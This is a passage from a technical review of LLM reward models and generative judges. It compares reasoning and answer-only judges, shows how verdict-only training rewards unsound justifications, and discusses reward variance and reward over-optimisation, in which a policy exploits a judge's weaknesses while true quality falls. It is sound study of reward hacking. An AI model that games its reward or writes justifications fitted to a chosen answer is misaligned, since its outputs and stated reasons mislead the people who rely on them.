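1. List the judge's training sources, including the origin of the prompts, the models that wrote the responses, and the people or models that supplied the labels. Include the base model's earlier training if its developers have disclosed it. Otherwise, a benchmark released after the base model is safer, provided that it doesn't reuse old prompts.

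2. Check for overlap with the test set. Short runs of common words can produce false matches, especially in long writing prompts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a rule that, apart from exact copies, removes a training prompt only if it also shares a specific detail with the test prompt, such as a title or a name. The rule removed 27 of 12,999 prompts. It's also worth reading the closest remaining matches.

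3. Change one factor at a time. To test newer models' responses, for example, collect them for questions that already have older models' responses, and label both sets in the same way. For changes of domain, several distances are more informative than one. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) groups test problems by how similar their meaning is to the training data. Its subjects are models that solve problems, not judges, but they improved on nearby problems and got worse on distant ones, which a single average would have hidden.

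4. Run the untrained base model on every test, with the same prompt and scoring rule. If it loses as much as the trained judge, the new items are probably just harder. A scalar reward model has no usable output layer before training, so the nearest substitute is its base model prompted as a generative judge, or another reward model trained on different data.

5. Report the in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores together, for both the judge and its base model. Suppose a base model scores 60% in-distribution and 55% out-of-distribution, and training raises these to 80% and 62%. The trained judge's drop of 18 points overstates the problem, since the base model also drops by 5. But training added 20 points on familiar data and only 7 on unfamiliar data, so about a third of the improvement carried over.

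The choice of judge should depend on accuracy on the unfamiliar data as well as the size of the drop. A judge that scores 58% on both tests has no drop, but it's less accurate on the unfamiliar data than the one that fell from 80% to 62%.

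## How well reasoning judges generalise

The main argument for reasoning judges is that checking a solution generalises better than relying on surface cues. For example, a judge that finds the right solution by looking for a boxed answer fails when the boxes are removed, but redoing the calculation should still work because the arithmetic is the same in any format. A language model has a lot of general knowledge before anyone trains it to judge, and writing out its reasoning lets it apply that knowledge to a case unlike any in its training pairs. Scalar and answer-only judges decide in a single pass, which training can more easily tie to a surface cue.

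Writing out reasoning may not help a judge generalise. Many reasoning judges learn only from whether their verdicts are correct, and with two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time. Suppose a judge reasons soundly on 60% of pairs and gets all of those right, but reasons unsoundly on the other 40% and gets half of those right by chance. It is right on 80% of pairs, and in a quarter of those cases training rewards unsound reasoning. Such a judge could learn to pick the winner by length or style and then write an argument to justify its choice. It would then do no better on unfamiliar data than a judge that wrote no reasoning.

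Testing on unfamiliar data can separate these accounts, ideally by comparing the reasoning judge with one that gives only an answer and was trained from the same base model on the same pairs. Few studies include such a comparison.

### The founding experiment

Mahan and colleagues made this comparison in 2024, starting every judge from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To train the reasoning judge, they had the model write reasoning and verdicts. They then used DPO to train it to prefer reasoning that reached the right verdict over reasoning that reached the wrong one. They did this in three rounds, each on a new third of the data.

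One set of judges was trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, coding and logic problems. On new UltraInteract pairs, the scalar models were right about 94% of the time and the reasoning judge 90.2%. The order reversed on RewardBench's Reasoning section, where the reasoning judge scored 87.2%, the answer-only judge 70.8% and the Bradley–Terry model below 50%. The base model, prompted to reason but without training as a judge, scored 76.6% on that section.

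The Bradley–Terry model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it must have learned something that led it to prefer the rejected solutions. RewardBench's mathematics pairs may explain this, since their chosen solutions tend to be the less detailed ones, and a model that had learned to prefer detail would get many of these pairs wrong. The model still failed to generalise, but the failure might have been smaller on a different mathematics test.

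The reasoning judge lost its advantage on the rest of RewardBench, where it scored 75.0% and the untrained judge scored 78.0%. Training on mathematics and code had therefore slightly weakened its judgment of chat and safety.

Training on UltraFeedback, which covers general requests, gave the reasoning judge a smaller advantage. The scalar, answer-only and reasoning judges all scored about 73 to 74% on new UltraFeedback pairs. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 81.9%, the answer-only judge 78.9% and the untrained judge 77.8%. Most of the reasoning judge's lead over the answer-only judge came from the Safety section.

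Even that lead depends on extra computation, because the reasoning judge's score is a majority vote over 32 verdicts per pair. With a single verdict, it scored 78.5%, slightly below the answer-only judge. An answer-only judge has little need for voting because it can output its most probable letter in one pass. Voting added 3.6 to 4.9 points on RewardBench for the reasoning judges trained on UltraInteract, too little to explain their 16-point lead on the Reasoning section.

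### Reasoning written to fit the answer

Mahan and colleagues also trained judges on after-the-fact rationales. They told a model which response was better, asked it to explain why, and fine-tuned the judge to write that explanation followed by the verdict. The table shows accuracy after each round of training on UltraInteract, with 32 votes.

| Round | Own reasoning: UltraInteract | Own reasoning: RewardBench | After-the-fact: UltraInteract | After-the-fact: RewardBench |
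|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5 | 78.0 | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 79.9 | 88.6 | 61.4 |
| 3 | 90.2 | 79.2 | 90.8 | 58.2 |

In every round, the after-the-fact judge improved on familiar data but got worse on RewardBench. Anyone who tested only on new UltraInteract pairs would have preferred it.

The two judges were also trained differently, one with DPO and the other with plain fine-tuning. But a third judge, fine-tuned on its own correct reasoning, scored 80.1% on UltraInteract and 72.0% on RewardBench, so the source of the reasoning matters even when the training method is the same.

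Mahan and colleagues suspect that the explanations were too unlike the model's own writing. The judge could reproduce them on familiar pairs but wrote something different on new ones. Consistent with this, a judge trained on UltraFeedback with reasoning from GPT-4 alone scored 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with 77.1% for one trained on its own reasoning. Another possibility is that a writer who is given the answer doesn't have to weigh the two responses, so a judge that imitates the resulting explanations learns to defend a verdict without learning how to reach one.

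### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a judge on reasoning it generates itself, rather than on explanations from another source. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their J1 judges on 22,000 synthetic response pairs, 17,000 with prompts from WildChat and 5,000 with prompts from MATH, a set of competition problems. In the WildChat pairs, the rejected response answered a deliberately altered version of the prompt.

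This affects which benchmarks count as unfamiliar. Many pairs in RewardBench's Chat Hard section also contain an answer to a similar but different prompt, so J1's improvement there from 46.1% to 80.3% at 8 billion parameters partly reflects performance on familiar data. Whitehouse and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose between versions of their models. PPE is a better test of generalisation, except for its mathematics part, which also uses MATH.

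| Part of PPE | Llama 8B, untrained | J1 8B | Llama 70B, untrained | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 62.9 | 70.0 | 73.1 | 86.0 |
| General knowledge | 56.3 | 65.6 | 72.1 | 79.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 51.4 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 65.9 |
| Programming | 50.1 | 53.1 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Instruction following | 52.8 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 |

The 70-billion-parameter judge gained most in mathematics, which it was trained on, but gained about 5 to 7 points on the other parts with checkable answers. The smaller judge gained only 1 to 3 points in science, programming and instruction following, and stayed close to chance. Training seems to carry over better when the base model already has the knowledge needed to check the new material.

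The training method also matters. EvalPlanner, an earlier reasoning judge, was trained with DPO on the same pairs. At 8 billion parameters, it scored 52.8% on PPE's checkable half, below both J1 (59.2%) and the untrained model (54.7%). J1 had no answer-only version, so these results can't show how much of its improvement came from reasoning.

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100,000 examples from the JudgeLM dataset, which were labelled by GPT-4. On JudgeLM's own test set, agreement with the labels was higher with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning by 0.1 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.7 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. On PandaLM, a separate test with human labels, the gains were 7.1 and 4.7 points. Larger gains on unfamiliar data would be expected if reasoning helps judges generalise,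 but the two methods differed in other ways too. For example, the reinforcement-learning reward also depended on how close the judge's marks were to GPT-4's.

The larger JudgeLRM model's advantage on PandaLM also grew with the share of prompts that called for reasoning, but that trend is based on only five categories. Longer reasoning did not help by itself. When Chen, Hu and colleagues added a small reward for writing more than 120 tokens, the model's F1 score on PandaLM fell from 75.1% to 71.3%.

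*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) has the cleanest comparison. It compares RRM, a set of reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning, with DirectJudge, a set of answer-only judges with the same base models and training data.

| Test | DirectJudge 7B | RRM 7B | DirectJudge 32B | RRM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
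| RewardBench, Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| PandaLM | 70.3 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 78.8 |

Reasoning added 10.5 and 7.4 points on mathematics and code. It raised scores in some other RewardBench sections and lowered them in others, with the smaller judge dropping most on Safety and the larger one on Chat Hard.

These judges may have seen RewardBench prompts in training, because their training data drew heavily on Skywork's preference pairs, whose first version overlapped with hundreds of those prompts. PandaLM is a safer test, but the gains there of 2.6 and 2.1 points on about 1,000 items could be due to chance. The comparison may also favor reasoning. The base models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, so an answer-only judge built on them can't use the skill they are best at.

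### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

There is good evidence that training judges only on their verdicts rewards unsound reasoning. In their work on natural-language feedback, Wang and colleagues compared judges' criticisms of responses with those people had written for the same pairs in HelpSteer3. The judges gave flawed criticism with 26.1% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% of those from RM-R1 7B, a trained reasoning judge. When models solved mathematics problems, correct answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning, because a guessed number is seldom right.

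"Flawed" here covers both false criticism and criticism that is true but misses the point. In one example of false criticism, a judge compares two responses explaining the causes of the French Revolution. It correctly picks the first for its structure but wrongly calls both factually correct, whereas the human annotator had objected to historical errors in the second. A language model did the matching, and its best versions were right on about nine in ten of the 49 critiques that Wang and colleagues had checked by hand.

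J1 8B changed its verdict on 36.8% of PPE's checkable pairs when the order of the responses was swapped, and each time it wrote a case for the response it favored. The 70-billion-parameter version changed its verdict on 21.9%.

The November 2026 study by Chen, Zhao and colleagues shows that training a judge only on its overall verdicts can make its reasoning worse. Their judge lists criteria, picks the better response on each, and then gives an overall verdict. Reinforcement learning on the overall verdict alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on individual criteria, measured against human feedback, fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The judge had learned to adjust its findings on the criteria to suit its overall verdict.

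Even so, its scores on other benchmarks did not fall. The 4-billion-parameter version rose from 83.1% to 83.5% on RewardBench and from 72.1% to 73.2% on RM-Bench. A judge can therefore generalise a little better while its explanations of its decisions get worse.

### Training the reasoning itself

To correct this, Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model to compare two responses on one criterion at a time, without seeing the judge's overall verdict. The judge's reward then became

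$$R = \mathbb{1}[v=v^*] \;+\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[\ell_i=\ell_i^{p}] \;+\; 0.2\,R_{\text{format}}$$

where $v$ is the judge's verdict, $v^*$ the label, $m$ the number of criteria, $\ell_i$ the judge's finding on criterion $i$ and $\ell_i^p$ the separate model's. Take the earlier question about the planet with the shortest day. Suppose a judge correctly picks the short answer, "Jupiter", and says that it wins on accuracy, brevity and detail. The long answer has more detail, so the judge would earn only two thirds of a point from the middle term. Another part of the training steered the judge towards good criteria.

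With both additions, accuracy on individual criteria reached 65.8%, compared with 54.3% for verdict-only training. The benefit on other benchmarks was much smaller. The 4-billion-parameter judge scored 85.3% on RewardBench and 74.0% on RM-Bench, 1.8 and 0.8 points higher than with verdict-only training.

The October 2026 study *Judging the Justification* treats a judge's reasoning as a "decision certificate" and scores it on three measures. Soundness measures whether its claims are supported, coverage measures whether it addresses the important differences, and decision support measures whether the verdict follows from it. The overall quality score is the cube root of the product of the three, so one very low score reduces it more than it would reduce a plain average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while their average is 0.63.

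The judge was trained on pairs from HelpSteer3, with eight judgments sampled for each pair. When some verdicts were right and others wrong, it learned to prefer a judgment with the right verdict. When all were right, it learned to prefer the best-argued judgment to the worst-argued, which training on verdicts alone can't teach. The judge was then tested on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which were unfamiliar to it.

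| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, verdicts only | Llama 3.1 8B, certificates | Qwen3 8B, verdicts only | Qwen3 8B, certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 64.6 | 69.6 | 73.1 | 77.8 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 59.0 | 60.9 | 69.8 | 70.9 |
| RM-Bench, code | 51.3 | 52.3 | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 78.4 | 85.0 | 90.2 | 91.4 |
| JudgeBench, overall | 39.1 | 42.6 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

Chat scores rose about five points in both models and mathematics scores only one or two, whereas adding reasoning to DirectJudge had helped most with mathematics and code. This makes sense if a judge usually has to check the answers to get a mathematics pair right but can get a chat pair right for almost any reason. The JudgeBench gains amount to about a dozen of its 350 pairs, so neither gain is convincing alone. The certificate-trained judges may also have had more training pairs, because verdict-only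 training can't use items on which every verdict was right.

To test more directly whether the judge's reasoning depends on the evidence, the researchers edited one response so that an important point no longer held, then checked whether the reasoning changed too. With certificate training, it changed in 88.9% of cases for the Llama judge, up from 64.5%, and in 93.4% for the Qwen judge, up from 87.2%. The researchers note that this doesn't prove the written reasoning produces the verdict.

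Wang and colleagues rewarded their judge, RM-NLHF, for making the same main criticisms as people, but only when its verdict was right. A second model learned to predict this reward for response pairs without human criticism. The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.7% across six benchmarks other than HelpSteer3, which was part of the training data, compared with 60.0% when trained on the same data with rewards only for its verdicts. So three different ways of supervising the reasoning have each improved results on other benchmarks, mostly by one to four points.

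### Judging writing

The strongest evidence against good generalisation comes from writing tasks. On RMGAP, a test of how well reward models generalise, no model exceeded 70% pairwise accuracy, and generative judges did much worse on writing tasks.

Wang and colleagues report a similar pattern for the RRM judges. On four general tests, RRM averaged 11.9 points more than its untrained base model at 7 billion parameters and 5.4 points more at 32 billion. On three tests of writing, the gains were only 0.1 and 0.6 points, respectively.

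A story contains no calculations to check and often no facts, so general knowledge helps less in judging it. Noisy labels may also explain some of the weakness, since one of these tests is WPB, on which even GPT-5 did poorly. More suitable training data might help. On LitBench, a test of creative writing, RRM 7B scored 53.8%, while the verdict-only version of RM-NLHF, which has the same base model but different training data, scored 65.4%.

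### What else could explain the gains

Wang and colleagues conclude that generative judges benefit more from size than scalar models do. The table gives average accuracy on the same six tests for generative judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters and scalar models with 8 and 70 billion.

| Judge | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 50.8 | 65.5 |
| RM-R1 | 56.4 | 69.1 |
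| RRM | 57.4 | 68.5 |
| RM-NLHF | 61.7 | 71.3 |
| Best scalar model | 66.9 | 70.3 |

At the smaller size, the best scalar model beats every reasoning judge. The reasoning judges improve much more with size than the scalar models do, but their base model, before any judge training, improves even more, by 14.7 points. Most of the benefit of size therefore comes from the base model, and judge training adds less to the larger model than to the smaller one. The comparison with scalar models is also rough, because the two scalar models come from different developers and Wang and colleagues tested only one with 70 billion parameters.

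Training data can matter as much as how the reasoning is treated. The verdict-only version of RM-NLHF averaged 60.0% on these tests, 2.6 points more than RRM 7B. Supervising RM-NLHF's reasoning made a smaller difference, adding 1.7 points.

Computation is the hardest factor to equalise, since a reasoning judge may write hundreds of tokens where an answer-only judge writes one. Sixteen votes raised RRM 7B's score on RewardBench from 82.2% to 84.8%, more than it had gained from reasoning. A developer could instead use the extra computation to run a larger answer-only judge. DirectJudge 32B scored 90.4% overall, well above RRM 7B with 16 votes, though RRM 7B still led on the Reasoning section by 93.8% to 90.9%.

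Because reasoning takes more compute and sometimes lowers accuracy, a judge could start with an answer-only verdict and reason only if the probability of that verdict fell below a threshold. Results for the 32-billion-parameter twins suggest that reasoning selectively could improve accuracy. Using whichever twin was better on each section of RewardBench would have scored about 92.5%, compared with 91.2% for always reasoning and 90.4% for never reasoning. However, the 92.5% figure depends on knowing each twin's scores in advance, while a real judge would have only its own confidence to go on.

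A judge's confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar data. A judge that relies on a misleading cue, as the Bradley–Terry model trained on UltraInteract apparently did, may give a wrong verdict with high confidence and skip the reasoning that could have corrected it. Developers should therefore set the confidence threshold for skipping reasoning using data from outside the judge's training distribution.

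## Whether benchmark scores predict results in use

A benchmark score can be a good predictor of how well a judge selects responses but a poor one of how well it trains a policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy stays fixed, and the judge only has to rank a good response first in a short list. In training, the judge's scores change the policy, which then generates different responses for the judge to score.

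### Selecting responses

Malik and colleagues tested how well 113 reward models select responses. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, including ones for mathematics, code, factual knowledge and chat. The researchers then graded the response that each reward model scored highest. The reward models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

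The Factuality subset best predicted the results. The mathematics subset strongly predicted results in both mathematics and code. The Focus and Ties subsets were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests directly requires those skills.

A correlation of 0.87 means that benchmark scores account for about three quarters of the variation in selection results. But the 113 models vary widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The correlation is weaker evidence about which of two leading models will get better selection results when their scores differ by a point or two.

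The number of responses matters too, because a reward model has more chances to overrate a bad response in a larger sample. On the programming part of PPE, Frick and colleagues found that many reward models began to pick worse responses as the sample grew towards 32.

### Training a policy

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version, so a higher score within that range made little difference.

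Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did much worse than this. They had been trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Both descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training, but the mismatch still removed much of the benefit. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different sets of prompts. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't close the gap.

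Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's family, instead of downloading the high-scoring model. They found that other benchmarks also predicted selection well and PPO results poorly. Ma and colleagues report that Personalized RewardBench correlates better with both.

The PPO experiment has two limits. All 17 reward models used the same tokenizer as the policy, which excluded many leading models. The results also cover only each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show whether some policies got worse later in training.

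### Human votes on trained policies

Frick and colleagues had people compare policies trained with different reward models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them all. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top-scoring response to each prompt with another chosen at random, then trained a copy of Llama on the pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine policies with each other and with three existing models.

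The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B got the highest rating of the nine, 1216. The policy trained with Nemotron-4-340B, the largest reward model, got the lowest, 1172. With a gap of 44 points, the top policy would be expected to win about 56% of direct comparisons with the bottom one. The original Llama model was rated 1178, and four of the nine trained policies scored no higher.

Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best single predictor of these ratings. The correlation was 0.77 for accuracy across all categories and 0.80 for accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak, and an average would hide that weakness. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings, though only among reward models that already did well on it.

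With nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The true correlation is probably lower, since the researchers compared many measures and this was one of the best.

This test also resembles selecting among responses more than PPO does. Each reward model scored a fixed set of responses from the original Llama model once, and scored none from the trained policy. That may be why accuracy was more predictive here than in the PPO experiment.

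### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose a policy has four possible responses to a prompt and writes each with equal probability. Two judges give them these marks.

| Response | True quality | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Each judge orders five of the six pairs correctly, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 83%. Judge 1 reverses A and B, so it selects B when given all four responses. Judge 2 reverses C and D but still selects A.

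Suppose the policy trains on the marks. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies a response's probability $p$ by $e^{p(r-\bar r)}$, where $r$ is the response's mark and $\bar r$ is the policy's current average mark, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

| Updates | Average mark from either judge | True quality with Judge 1 | True quality with Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
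| 0 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Very many | 9.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |

The average mark is the same in both runs at every stage, so a developer who watched only the reward couldn't tell the runs apart. With Judge 1, the policy first improves because it drops C and D. It then moves from A to B and ends up worse than it started. This is reward over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall.

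Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that in real training the policy also drifts towards unfamiliar text, which forces the reward model to extrapolate. A benchmark with stored responses can't test the reward model on text that the policy has yet to write.

### Reward variance

Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between rewards. Suppose a third judge ranks all four responses correctly but gives them rewards of 5.65, 5.55, 5.45 and 5.35. It would always select the best response, but in training, one update would raise the true quality only from 4.75 to 4.83, far less than with Judge 1. Multiplying the rewards by a constant would fix this here, so a fair comparison puts all rewards on the same scale first.

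Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this effect. They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards for responses $y$ and $y'$ that the policy itself writes to a prompt $x$, which equals

$$\operatorname{Var}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

They proved that, other things being equal, as the variance shrinks, the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound on the time is 10 times higher.

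One experiment used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward. Five other reward models were trained on its preferences, with different mixtures of the policy's own responses and UltraFeedback responses. A seventh reward kept every ranking of the true reward but shrank the differences. The table shows four of the seven rewards, all on the same scale.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
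|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with shrunken differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy improved significantly more slowly with the shrunken reward than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately shrunken reward, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

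Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because less accurate reward models stopped improving the policy sooner and could lead to over-optimisation. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's own responses were particularly ineffective for training. An average of reward variance and accuracy predicted early improvement better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

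Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give one policy's responses clearly different scores and another's nearly equal scores. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy, so no single ranking could identify the best one for every policy.

### Errors that do no harm

The two judges in the example made errors of very different importance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies such errors as harmful, benign or beneficial. Overrating a bad response is harmful if training makes the policy produce that response more often. An error on a response that the policy almost never produces is usually benign. An error on a response with a below-average reward is usually benign too, because training generally makes that response less likely anyway.

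More surprisingly, some reward errors help the policy learn. Suppose the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy produces the mediocre one much more often than the best. With accurate rewards, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre response, because it is common and well above average. The policy then rarely produces the best response and can take a very long time to find it. If the mediocre response wrongly gets −1, the policy shifts directly to the best one.

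Shang and colleagues used these ideas to define harm-aware accuracy, which forgives errors that are unlikely to matter. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward of the policy's own responses to a prompt. An item counts as correct if

$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-) \;<\; \max\{\,r(x,y^+),\ \bar r\,\}$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen response and the $y_k^-$ are the rejected ones. Suppose the average is 5, the chosen response gets 3 and the only rejected response gets 4. Ordinary accuracy counts an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because the rejected response is below average. If the rejected response gets 6, both count an error.

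They tested the measure by training four small policies with each of 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policies' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible improvement. But none of the correlations reached 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.8. Counting only harmful errors makes sense in theory, but it isn't yet a dependable way to choose a reward model.

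### Similar scores, opposite effects

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two generative judges that looked equally good: Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, and RRM-32B, one of the reasoning judges discussed earlier. Each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following. The one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

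| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | | |
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| PPE, human votes | 65.2 | 65.1 |
| **Correct verdicts with unsound reasons** | | |
| HelpSteer3 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE, human votes | 36.9 | 62.4 |

The lower half of the table comes from a check of the judges' written reasons. For each pair, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation of why the chosen response was better, combining human annotators' reviews on HelpSteer3 and working from the label alone elsewhere. It then picked out the decisive points, such as a calculation error, and checked whether the judge had named them. For example, if a user is upset about a failed presentation and a judge picks the kinder response because it has bullet points, the verdict is correct but the judge fails the check.

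Lai and colleagues then used the same check in training. They rewarded a judge only if its verdict was right and its reasons matched the reference. They compared these judges with others trained on the same data but rewarded for correct verdicts alone.

| Judge, starting from Qwen3-14B | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Unsound reasons on HelpSteer3 | Average score of the policy it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
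| No judge training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 | 61.7 |

Every judge raised the policy's score above its starting point of 53.9. Training the judge on verdicts made it more accurate but made its reasons worse, and this hardly helped the policy. Checking the reasons added 2.3 points to the policy's average score, mostly from gains on conversational tests.

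Lai and colleagues calculated a fidelity score, the share of all items on which a judge gets both the verdict and the reasons right. Across their judges, this score correlated with the policies' average scores at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

This contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Among the six other judges, whose results the paper lists in full, accuracy correlates with the policies' scores at 0.65 to 0.81, and fidelity at 0.81 to 0.92. So accuracy was a fair guide to most of these judges, but it did not reveal the problem with RRM-32B, the one that did serious damage. The fidelity score also depends on which reasons Gemini labels as correct, and a preference may have more than one good justification.

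### The scaling study of October 2026

If unsound reasoning makes a judge a poor source of training signal, an answer-only judge might sometimes be better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared reasoning and answer-only judges on creative writing. Lile and Rafailov also worked on the 2024 experiment by Mahan and colleagues.

One study used pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and treated the story with more votes as the better one. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs to predict the winner without written reasoning. This model, called Gold, agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs and served as the standard for the rest of the study.

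The researchers then had Gold label more story pairs, which they used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the answer-only judges by ordinary fine-tuning and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. At every size, the reasoning judge matched Gold's labels on held-out pairs more often than the answer-only judge did.

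The researchers then used each judge to train policies with online DPO. The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and an update makes the preferred story more likely. The updated policy writes the next pairs, so the judge always evaluates stories from the latest policy. Every 10 steps, Gold compared the policies' stories, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess.

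| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and the interval excludes zero in five of those seven. The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals account for chance in the comparisons but not for differences between training runs, and each setting had only one run per judge.

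More accurate versions of the same judge didn't always train better policies. Researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250, with an accuracy of 79.2%, trained a better policy than the one from step 300, with 82.3%.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. One run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge showed clear over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, Gold's rating of the policy fell from 803 to 501, while the training judge's rating rose from 1808 to 1972. A policy trained with the original Qwen3 model as its reasoning judge ended with a higher Gold rating, 542.

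Increasing the judge's size usually helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Training with the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge produced the best 4-billion-parameter policy, but among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked at about step 130, far earlier than the smaller ones, perhaps because a more capable policy finds a judge's weaknesses sooner.

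Raychev and colleagues caution that the comparison covers only creative writing, where reasoning judges already had trouble generalising. They add that the two kinds of judge were trained differently, so written reasoning may not explain the result. They also note that Gold is an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges trained on its labels.

A second judge, a larger Qwen3 model, gave an inconclusive result. It compared 80 pairs of stories from the policies' best checkpoints in two settings and chose the story from the answer-only judge's policy in 42, or 52.5%, with an interval of 42 to 63%. Repetition in the stories is another reason for doubt. When both policy and judge had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy began with the same line. Readers would probably tire of that quickly, but Gold compared only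 two stories at a time.

### A study that favored reasoning judges

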